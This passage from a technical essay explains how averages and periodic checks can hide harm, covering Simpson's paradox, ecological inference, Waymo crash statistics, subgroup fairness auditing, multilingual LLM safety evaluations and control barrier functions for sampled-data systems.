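| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 21.4% | 8.8% |
| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 18.4% | 3.2% |

About 40% of Italy's confirmed patients were 70 or older, compared with 12% of China's. Von Kügelgen and colleagues separated the effect of this age difference from the effect of differing death rates at each age. China's overall death rate would have fallen by about 0.8 percentage points if it had kept its own mix of ages but had Italy's death rate at each age. It would have risen by about 3.3 points if China had kept its own death rate at each age but had Italy's mix of ages.

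An Italian official estimating how many confirmed patients will die needs the overall rate, while someone who wants to know where a 75-year-old patient was safer needs the rates by age. Even the rates by age are uncertain because they count only confirmed cases. A country that tests mainly people with severe symptoms will report a higher death rate at every age than if it tested more widely.

Italy lost its advantage within age groups in mid-March, around the time of reports that hospitals in the north were close to collapse. Its rates then became worse even after adjusting for age. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also compared 11 countries and a cruise ship, the *Diamond Princess*, with one another. In 64 of the 132 ordered pairs, the effect of age and the effect of everything else pointed in opposite directions.

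A trend over time can reverse in the same way when the population changes. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a study of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Answers that people wrote later in a session appeared more likely to be accepted as the best answer. But among sessions of the same length, each successive answer was less likely to be accepted. People who have long sessions tend to write better answers, and only they are still writing late in a session. A falling rate of complaints about a product could be misleading for a similar reason if the people the product harmed have stopped using it.

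### Inferring facts about people from facts about groups

In Simpson's paradox, the analyst has both the total and the subgroup figures, and they point in opposite directions. People commit the *ecological fallacy* when they have only group data and assume that a relation between groups also holds between individuals.

The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. Immigrants were somewhat less likely to be able to read than people born in the United States, with a correlation of +0.118 among individuals between being born abroad and being unable to read (correlations run from −1 to 1). Across states, however, the correlation between the share of residents born abroad and the share who could not read was −0.526, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was highly literate. Someone who saw only the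 state figures could wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

Robinson also found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine larger census divisions. The sign was right this time, but the relation looked stronger as the groups became coarser. A safety regulator who has only district averages could get either the sign or the strength of a relation wrong, and so protect the wrong people or misjudge how much more danger they are in.

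Group data do contain some information about individuals, and in 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed how to extract it. If a share $a$ of a district's residents are over 65 and a share $b$ are ill, the share who are both must lie between

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(a,b).$$

The reasoning is the same as for the bounds on the fraction of patients whom a new drug harms. Suppose two districts have 100 residents each. The first has 20 people over 65 and 10 ill people, so between 0 and 10 of its older residents are ill. The second has 90 people over 65 and 60 ill people. Only 10 of its residents are younger, so at least 50 of the ill are over 65. Across both districts, between 50 and 70 of the 110 older people are ill, or 45% to 64%. At most 20 of the 90 younger people are ill, or 22%. The district totals therefore show that older residents are ill at a higher rate,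 even without individual medical records.

With only the combined totals for the two districts, the ranges would be 0–64% for older people and 0–78% for younger ones, and we could not draw that conclusion. Finer data help because the bounds apply within each district separately, and the data help most when a district consists almost entirely of one group. If the second district had 60 older residents and 30 ill residents of any age, all 40 ill people in the two districts could be under 65, even though the district with more older people would still have more illness.

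### Redrawing the zones

Group data also depend on where somebody drew the boundaries. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Imagine a city with four quarters of equal population:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40% over 65, 20% ill | 30% over 65, 30% ill |
| South | 30% over 65, 10% ill | 20% over 65, 20% ill |

If the health department divides the city into a northern and a southern zone, the northern zone has more older people (35% against 25%) and more illness (25% against 15%). If it divides the same residents into a western and an eastern zone, the western zone also has more older people (35% against 25%) but less illness (15% against 25%).

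Across the 99 counties of Iowa, the share of older people and the share of Republican voters had a correlation of about 0.35. In 1979 the geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor showed that merging the counties into larger zones could make the correlation strongly negative or almost perfectly positive, depending on how they drew the zones.

Zone size also affects whether a limit on averages detects harm. In the city with 100 water districts, one district had 400 units of contaminant, the others had 5 each, and harm began above 50. If an inspector averages over zones of eight districts, the zone containing the bad district has a mean of 54.4, which is above the harmful level. With zones of ten, that mean drops to 44.5, and every zone's mean is below the harmful level. So a specification that limits zone averages also needs to fix the zones, preferably without leaving the choice to the operator.

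### Waymo's crash statistics and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, faces most of these problems when it compares its cars with human drivers. It reports that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That rate is 82% lower than its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers.

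Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on similar roads. The human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage data from the counties where Waymo operates, covers only passenger vehicles, and excludes freeways. It also includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas, Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. In the imaginary fleet, this method would compare the new controller's 2.2 crashes with the 1.6 that the old controller would have had on the same roads, showing that the new controller crashes more.

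The matching cannot account for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison understates the advantage of Waymo's cars if they do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share.

Still, no reweighting of the five cities could put Waymo's rate above the human benchmark, because Waymo's highest rate, 0.86 in Los Angeles, is below the lowest benchmark, 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's injury rate is also lower for every type of crash in its table, though the reduction is only 48% for rear-end crashes, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

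Independent researchers reached a similar overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The rate of these reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% *higher* in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the increase may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only the 68% average would not know about it.

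On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

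The ban does not contradict the crash statistics, because they exclude such incidents for two reasons. They cover only surface streets, and these incidents happened on freeways. They also count only crashes, so they omit a car that drives past workers in a closed lane without hitting anyone, even if it comes close. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted from these incidents, *Fortune* reported in November 2026.

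Even if cars started hitting people in construction zones, the average would barely move. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone, and that the injury crash rate there is 100 per million miles, more than 25 times the human average. This would add only 0.01 to Waymo's overall rate of 0.67. Protecting road workers would require a separate limit on injury crashes in construction zones.

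Waymo also combines miles from all its software versions, since separating them would make the statistics less precise. If a faulty update doubled the injury rate over the next 10 million miles, the cumulative figure would rise to only about 0.7. Waymo relies on separate safety tests before each release to catch such a fault.

Waymo plans to publish separate results for freeways once it has driven enough miles on them for a statistical comparison. If it added those miles to the existing total, its crash rate could fall because freeways have fewer crashes per mile, even if its cars were getting worse on both freeways and other roads.

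## How can harmed subgroups be found when nobody has named them?

Waymo can publish separate injury rates for each city and type of crash because somebody thought of those categories and recorded them. A harmed group may instead be defined by a combination of recorded attributes that nobody thought to check, or by something that nobody recorded. Software can search the combinations, within limits, but finding an unrecorded difference requires new data or new assumptions.

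### Fairness gerrymandering

One safeguard is to list the groups that matter and limit the harm in each. Suppose a hospital's alarm system is allowed to miss at most 10% of emergencies in each of four groups: men, women, patients under 60, and patients 60 or older. Each combination of sex and age group has 100 emergencies.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 missed | 20 missed | 10% |
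| Women | 20 missed | 0 missed | 10% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The system passes all four checks, although it misses a fifth of the emergencies among older men and younger women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). In their example, a classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women, yet half of each sex and half of each race get the label.

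Checking every pair of attributes is not enough either. Suppose half of the patients in each combination of sex and age group don't speak English. The system misses 20% of emergencies among patients who have exactly one or all three of the attributes male, over 60 and not speaking English, and none among the rest. The miss rate is then 10% for every attribute and every pair of attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are $2^{20}$ full combinations, more than a million.

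Nor can a specification protect every conceivable group, because the patients whose emergencies the system missed are themselves a group, with a miss rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only a class $\mathcal{G}$ of groups that fairly simple rules can define, such as combinations of attributes. If $\alpha(g)$ is the share of the population in group $g$ and $\beta(g)$ is the gap between the group's error rate and the overall rate, they require

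$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

Because the condition multiplies by the group's size, a modest sample is enough to check it, but it gives small groups little protection. With $\gamma = 0.005$, it allows an error rate 5 points above average for a group with 10% of the population, and 50 points above for a group with 1%.

### Auditing is as hard as learning

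If the system misses more emergencies among older men, knowing that a patient is an older man helps to predict a miss. An auditor can therefore look for the rule in $\mathcal{G}$ that best predicts the system's errors. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that beats guessing whenever some rule in the class does so by a clear margin, even if no rule is perfect. Learning theorists had already shown that this problem is hard, so under standard assumptions no algorithm can audit every population in polynomial time, even when the groups are combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

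That result concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often work on real data. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, used linear regression as the auditor. In each round, a learner fits a classifier that balances accuracy against unfairness to the groups found so far, and the auditor looks for the group with the largest remaining violation. When the task was to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, this reduced the largest violation the auditor could find from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the classifier's error rose from 12% to 16%. On census data about incomes, the process had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. Classifiers that equalized error rates only for single attributes did much worse on subgroups in three of the four data sets.

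An auditor of this kind can overlook a group, so the violation it finds is only a lower bound on the worst one. Kearns and colleagues also checked 400 groups defined by two attributes by brute force, and found that training had reduced the largest violation from 0.028 to below 0.0028. This is reassuring only for those two attributes, because the full audit used 18, far too many for brute force. An audit that finds no violation therefore doesn't give a verifier a guarantee for every group in $\mathcal{G}$.

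### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

These audits need a table of attributes, which image datasets may lack. The label "collapsed lung" can cover cases that differ greatly in appearance and danger. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a model does badly on such an unlabeled subset.

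A model trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87, where AUC is the probability that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. A radiologist who looked through the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 among cases with a drain and 0.77 among those without one. The overall AUC mostly reflected the cases with drains, which made up 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set. The cases without drains matter more, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment.

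Another model detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. But it found only 91.1% of the 81 fractures in the cervical region of the hip. That region had about an eighth of the fractures but about 7 of the roughly 12 that the model missed.

### Clustering a model's errors

Reading through mistakes takes a specialist's time, and the specialist may not see the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate the search:

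1. Take all the test images with one label, and record the internal numbers that the model computes for each just before its output.
2. Use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the images into two, three, four and five clusters.
3. For each number of clusters, consider those with more than 100 images and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centers are farthest apart, and have a person look at the images.

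On the chest X-rays, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where the model had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, against 0.91 overall. Images showing the disease made up similar shares of the two clusters, 12% and 8%.

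Later tools make the clusters easier to interpret. *CASPER* (2026) describes how Domino groups examples by both content and error, in a representation shared by images and text, and then finds a phrase that describes each group. People still have to choose how many groups to look for, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that they often do so by rule of thumb. A more basic problem is that networks learn to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to their task. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that if a subtle difference in how a scanner produced the image causes the errors, the learned features may no longer contain that difference.

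### Multicalibration

A model that forecasts harm is *calibrated* if 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk are harmed, and likewise for every other level of risk. That 10% is also an average. Suppose 1,000 people, 150 of whom work night shifts, each have a forecast of 10%, and 100 of them are harmed. If 55 of those 100 work night shifts, the risk is about 37% for night workers and about 5% for everyone else.

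*Multicalibration* requires the forecasts to be right within many overlapping groups at once. Let $f(X)$ be the forecast for a person with features $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if harm occurs and 0 if not. In its simplest form the condition is

$$\Big|E\big[\mathbf{1}\{X \in g\}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in I\}\,(Y - f(X))\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every group $g$ in a chosen collection and every interval $I$ of forecasts. The usual algorithm finds the group and interval with the worst mismatch, corrects the forecasts there, and repeats, because one correction can upset another group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only groups that somebody specified or that the search flagged.

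Engineers often struggle to specify the subgroups a model might harm, according to *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). Their method, which Meta uses on hundreds of models, needs only a list of features. It trains decision trees to predict a model's remaining errors from those features and the model's own forecast, adds the correction, and repeats until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The method improved log loss, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, for 88.7% of the more than 120 Meta models tested. Log loss is averaged over each model's users, so this result doesn't show how the worst-off group fared, although Tax and colleagues also report better multicalibration on public data sets.

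Multicalibration makes forecasts of harm more accurate but doesn't reduce the harm itself. It is useful for a safety specification because a limit on a group's predicted risk protects the group only if the prediction is accurate for that group.

### Training for the worst group

Developers can also try to improve the model where it is weakest. If every training example has a group label, they can minimize the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

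$$\min_\theta \max_g \; E[\ell_\theta(X,Y) \mid g],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell_\theta$ is its loss on one example. The standard method, GroupDRO, repeatedly shifts weight toward the groups with high losses and updates the model. A group's size doesn't enter this objective, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

Other methods need fewer labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps a network's learned features and retrains only the last layer on a small data set with balanced groups. Developers still need some group labels to tune JTT or to balance DFR's data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses medical images that lack the records needed to define groups, a case these methods mostly don't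 cover.

Giving more weight to errors also gives more weight to bad labels. In the bone and joint X-rays, the labels marked only 60% of degenerative joint disease cases as abnormal. If the first model correctly called one of the remaining cases abnormal, JTT would count that as a mistake and give the wrong label more weight when training the second model.

### Safety scores for language models

Evaluations of language models often report a single safety score. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that 73.2% of responses were safe on average, but scores for particular models and topics ranged from 8.7% to 100%. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of refusing to produce hate speech varied within one model by up to 42% depending on the group targeted.

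Some harms don't appear in general scores. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with people with disabilities to write 175 prompts and judge three models' answers. They rated 23.6% of all answers harmful, with rates of 37.3% for prompts about vision and 17.5% for prompts about neurodiversity or learning. One harmful answer told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done, which a filter for toxic language would not catch. Many of the prompts were adversarial, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

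Evaluators have studied language more than any other division between subgroups. In *RedVox* (2026), a test of eight speech models, 5.1% of responses in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but 35 to the 375 versions of those prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

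The gap between languages has nearly closed for the strongest models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) found that frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed by at most one percentage point between widely and less widely used languages. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and across four languages including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four. English made up a quarter of the prompts, so the other three languages must have averaged about 0.49, and the four-language average understated the gap.

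The harmed group can also be one that nobody thought was at risk. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations failed most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of harmful prompts in English but only 12.3% in Bengali. An evaluator who followed earlier research and looked for failures only in less common languages would have missed this.

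### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an evaluator tests $n$ independent cases from a group and sees no harm. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 30 cases the approximation gives 10%, so 30 clean cases are not enough to rule out a 10% rate with any room to spare. (The exact bound is 9.5%. The more usual two-sided interval extends to 11.6%.) The 75 clean English prompts put the Llama model's unsafe rate on similar prompts below about 4%.

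Three cases without a failure show very little, yet some evaluations try each prompt only a few times. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three attempts. For any one such pair, this rules out only failure rates above 63%.

The bound applies to one group chosen in advance. An evaluator who tests 1,000 groups at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms even if no group is worse than the rest. Some groups will also appear unharmed by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of groups $m$, so the upper bound becomes roughly $(3+\ln m)/n$.

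| Clean cases per group | Upper bound, one group | Upper bound, 1,000 groups at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 96% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.2% |

Correcting for multiple comparisons across a thousand groups takes only about three times as many cases per group as testing a single group, but those cases can be hard to get. A group with 1% of the population supplies about 30 cases in a random sample of 3,000, and a group defined by a full combination of 20 attributes may supply none. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, warn that protecting every combination loses the statistical power that made group measures attractive.

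This is consistent with Kearns and colleagues' result that $2^d$ groups can be audited with a sample that grows only in proportion to $d$, because that sample bounds each group's error gap multiplied by its size. If a population is divided into a million equal groups, that product is at most a millionth for each, however badly the system treats its members.

Evaluators who find a suspicious group by searching should test it on data not used in the search, because the search picks out groups that look bad partly by chance. They can search one half of the data and test a few candidates on the other half, so that they have to correct for multiple comparisons only among those few.

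### When nobody recorded the attribute

Nobody had labeled the chest drains, but they were visible in the images, so clustering could pick them up. Other attributes aren't reflected in the data at all. Suppose a chatbot's advice harms 10% of its users, and the company knows only each user's age, which is unrelated to the harm. Every user may have had a 10% chance of harm, or a tenth of the users may have a medical condition that makes the advice dangerous, and it harmed all of them and nobody else. Both explanations would produce the same records, so no algorithm could use those records to tell which is true, however many users there are. In a world model that represents users only by age, people of the same age with and without the condition share a cell.

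Following the same users through two separate pieces of advice can help the company tell the explanations apart. Under the first explanation, 1% of users would be harmed both times; under the second, 10% would. This can show that some users are at much higher risk, but to learn why, somebody has to record the condition for at least a sample of users.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, show how much such information can change a safety rating. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money, and had another AI model rate the answers for safety from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the rater scored the answers about 5, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with low income, heavy debt and a chronic illness, it scored the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The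 exact scores depend on the AI rater, which Kempermann and colleagues did not validate against human experts, but the drop appeared for all three models and both subjects. Adding facts about the user to the question narrowed the gap but did not close it, even when professionals had chosen the facts most relevant to safety.

Buyl and De Bie note that people often hesitate to share sensitive information because they don't trust that it will be used for their benefit, and that revealing someone's sexual orientation, for example, can put that person in danger. The people an evaluator most needs to find may therefore have the best reasons to stay out of the data.

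## Can a system be unsafe between the moments at which it is checked?

Harm can also be missing from the data because it happens between two measurements. Suppose a driverless car travels at up to 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour), and a proof of its safety covers only its positions at 0.1-second intervals. The car can move 3 meters between checks. If an obstacle 1 meter thick stands in the road, the car can be a meter in front of it at one check and a meter beyond it at the next. Both positions are safe, so the proof succeeds even though the car drove through the obstacle.

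An engineer can fix this by enlarging the obstacle by 1.5 meters on every side and requiring every checked position to lie outside the enlarged version. No moment is more than 0.05 seconds from a check, so every point on the car's path lies within 1.5 meters of a checked point, and the car can't touch the real obstacle. In general, with a top speed $v$ and a time $T$ between checks, the obstacle has to grow by $vT/2$.

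This applies the all-states-safe rule to time. A cell now contains all the paths that pass through the same checked positions, and enlarging the obstacle ensures that every path in an accepted cell is safe. The enlargement also closes a 3-meter gap between two obstacles, even though a careful driver could get through. Checking every 0.01 seconds would reduce the margin to 15 centimeters.

### Control barrier functions

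The enlarged obstacle is enough to test a planned path. A controller that chooses its inputs as it goes needs a rule for choosing them, and control theorists often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The goal is *forward invariance*, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. To achieve this, it is enough that at every moment

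$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set, and the limit falls to zero at the edge. For $h$ to count as a control barrier function, some available input must satisfy the condition in every safe state.

Suppose the controller sets the car's speed directly, $h$ is the distance in meters to the obstacle ahead, and $\alpha(h)=20h$. At 1.5 meters, the car may drive at 30 meters per second. If the controller adjusts the speed continuously, the car slows down as it gets closer and never reaches the obstacle.

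But a digital controller holds each input constant until it takes the next sample. Holding 30 meters per second for 0.1 seconds carries the car 3 meters, through the obstacle and half a meter past it. The car met the condition when the sample was taken but violated it almost immediately, because the speed limit had dropped to 29.8 meters per second after one centimeter.

### Adding a margin to the condition

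Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, make the condition stricter at each sample:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h) + \nu.$$

The margin $\nu$ has to cover the most that the condition can worsen before the next sample. The state can move at most $T\Delta$ in that time, where $T$ is the time between samples and $\Delta$ is the state's top speed. A *Lipschitz constant* bounds how much a function changes per unit of distance. If $l$ is a Lipschitz constant for the two sides of the condition together, then $\nu = lT\Delta$ is enough.

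For the car, $l$ is 20, so $\nu$ is $20\times0.1\times30=60$ and the permitted speed becomes $20h-60$. A car 4.5 meters from the obstacle may still drive at 30 meters per second, and at the next sample it is 1.5 meters away. The formula then gives $-30$, so the car has to reverse at full speed, although stopping would be safe. A car without a reverse gear would have no permitted input.

The best of the methods that Breeden and colleagues propose uses a bound on the second derivative of $h$. Let $\eta$ be the fastest rate at which $dh/dt$ can fall between samples. Their condition is then

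$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\frac{\gamma}{T}h + \frac{T\eta}{2},$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The car's speed is constant between samples, so $\eta$ is zero. With $\gamma=1$, the condition says only that the car may not travel farther in one step than the distance it has left. At 1.5 meters the limit is 15 meters per second, and the condition refuses no speed that is safe for that step.

Breeden and colleagues compare methods by their *physical margin*, which is how much each method effectively shrinks the safe set. Their first test uses a simple model of a wheeled vehicle that moves at up to 5 units per second and must go around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units.

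| How the method bounds the change between samples | Margin at 0.1 s | At 0.01 s | At 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Lipschitz formula | $1.2\times10^{42}$ | 420 | 0.010 |
| Improved Lipschitz formula | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Largest change in the condition itself | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

In the earlier formula, from Shaw Cortez and colleagues, the possible drift grows exponentially with the time step, so the formula is useless at 0.1 seconds. The improved Lipschitz margin is close to the 0.5 units the vehicle can travel in one step. Sampling ten times as often makes the Lipschitz margin ten times smaller but the second-derivative margin a hundred times smaller.

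These differences determined whether the vehicle could complete its task. Breeden and colleagues tested seven versions of the methods with samples 0.1 seconds apart. Some versions recalculate the margin at each sample from the states the system could reach before the next one. Under three of the seven, the vehicle turned away from its target. Three also failed a second test, in which a spacecraft had to turn an instrument without pointing it within 36 degrees of an object such as the sun. When the vehicle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide, only the two versions based on the second derivative succeeded.

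Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, avoid derivatives. Their controller predicts $h$ at the next sample and keeps the prediction at or above a margin. This margin is the steepest slope of $h$ times the top speed times $T$. For the car it is 3 meters, twice the original 1.5, because the argument relies only on the later of two checks. The method also works when safety depends directly on the input, such as when a vehicle on a slope may roll over if it turns too sharply. In a simulation on uneven ground, it prevented rollovers that the unfiltered controller would have caused.

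In another of their simulations, Tan and colleagues used a margin of 0.01. The object started at a speed of 2 and the time step was 0.1, so their formula gives a margin of at least 0.2. The object stayed within its limits, but the theorem did not guarantee this. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) extends the method to moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics.

### Running out of permitted inputs

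A controller may have to meet several requirements at once, and margins make those requirements more likely to conflict. In *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) simulated a robot that had to go around a circular obstacle and reach a target behind it within five seconds, with new inputs every 0.1 seconds. Under a standard barrier controller, the robot cut into the obstacle when it started facing it or 15 degrees away from it.

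Liu and colleagues then added a margin based on the second derivative. The robot no longer hit the obstacle, but it ran out of permitted inputs. The safety condition was too strict at those two headings, and the condition for reaching the target in time was too strict at 30 and 90 degrees.

A relaxed version solved both problems. The strict condition requires the barrier function to be above a positive level at the next sample. When no input can achieve this, the relaxed version lowers the level toward zero, but never below it. The robot may then approach the edge faster than planned but must not cross it. In tests, it reached the target safely from every heading tried. The guarantee depends on a bound on the second derivative, which Liu and colleagues estimate from five points within each interval. The original problem recurs on a smaller scale between those points, so they add a Lipschitz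 allowance for what happens there.

### Accepting small violations

Many engineers sample fast and tolerate whatever violations remain. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) formalize this approach in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*. They call a system *practically safe* if, for any distance $R$, a short enough sampling period keeps the state within $R$ of the safe set at every sampling instant. This is weaker than forward invariance because it allows the state to leave the safe set slightly and does not cover the time between samples.

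Taylor and colleagues defend the weaker standard on practical grounds. The constants in the margins are hard to estimate, and high estimates make a controller very conservative. Sampling fast enough to shrink the margins may be impractical and may also excite behavior that the model leaves out. They add that violations between samples can be too small to matter, or even to detect, at high sampling rates. When they tested their method on simulated pendulums, the largest distance from the safe set shrank once the sampling period was short enough.

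That argument is reasonable for a pendulum that leans a little too far, but not for a car that passes through an obstacle between checks. An engineer who knows the top speed $v$ can at least limit how far the system strays, because a practically safe system is never more than $R + vT/2$ from the safe set.

Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, deal with the whole interval. They first prove that, under mild conditions, fast enough sampling keeps $h$ above $-d$ at all times, for any positive $d$. They then keep $h$ from becoming negative at all by changing the controller:

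$$k(x) = k_{\text{nom}}(x) + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}L_g h(x)^{\top}.$$

Here $k_{\text{nom}}$ is the original controller, $L_g h$ measures how strongly each input changes $h$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the correction, which pushes the system away from danger. If the inputs can affect $h$ everywhere on the edge of the safe set, and sampling is fast enough, the correction outweighs the error from holding the input constant.

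Bahati and colleagues simulated a car following a slower one. When it started exactly at the minimum safe distance, the original controller let it get too close at every sampling frequency they tried. The corrected controller kept it at a safe distance as long as it sampled fast enough. This correction requires stronger inputs, but it lets the system enter the strip along the edge of the safe region that the physical margins of Breeden and colleagues rule out. The theorem guarantees safety only for very short sampling periods, and how short depends on constants that are difficult to find.

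Bahati and colleagues also describe a controller that avoids unnecessary sampling by updating its input only when the barrier condition is about to fail. This works if something monitors the condition continuously, but a digital monitor would also leave gaps between its checks.

### Rules about time

Engineers often write requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules such as "the concentration always stays below 50" or "the valve closes within five seconds of an alarm". Suppose an inspector measures a contaminant's concentration in a town's water once an hour and gets 45, 46 and 44 units. These samples satisfy the first rule even if the concentration rose to 70 for twenty minutes between two of them. This can happen even when nobody times a discharge to avoid the inspector. Samples can also suggest a violation when there was none. If a rule requires the disinfectant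 to reach a certain level at some point, the samples may miss the moment when it does.

*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) notes that samples can show that a continuous signal satisfies a rule only if the sampling times and the signal meet certain conditions. These conditions are usually stated in terms of *robustness*, a number that measures how far a signal is from breaking the rule. For the rule "always below 50", robustness is the smallest value of 50 minus the concentration, which is 4 for the inspector's samples. A signal with positive robustness satisfies the rule and one with negative robustness violates it, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) explains, but a robustness of zero does not show whether the signal satisfies the rule.

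*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a result that can extend a guarantee from the samples to the times between them. If two signals never differ by more than $\epsilon$, their robustness differs by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the quantities in the rule (here 1). If the concentration can change by at most 6 units an hour, it is always within 3 units of the nearest sample. Because the samples have a robustness of 4, the real concentration stayed below 50 throughout. If it could change by 10 units an hour, it could differ from the nearest sample by 5 units, and the samples would not show whether it stayed below 50.

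*Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) treats the robustness of a sampled signal as an approximation, and cites Fainekos and colleagues' bound on the error, which holds when sampling is dense enough for the rule being checked. Deadlines also need a correction, because an event can happen at any time between two samples. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) therefore widens the time limits. If the samples show that a valve closes within five sampling periods, the guarantee for continuous time is that it closes within six.

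### Learned controllers

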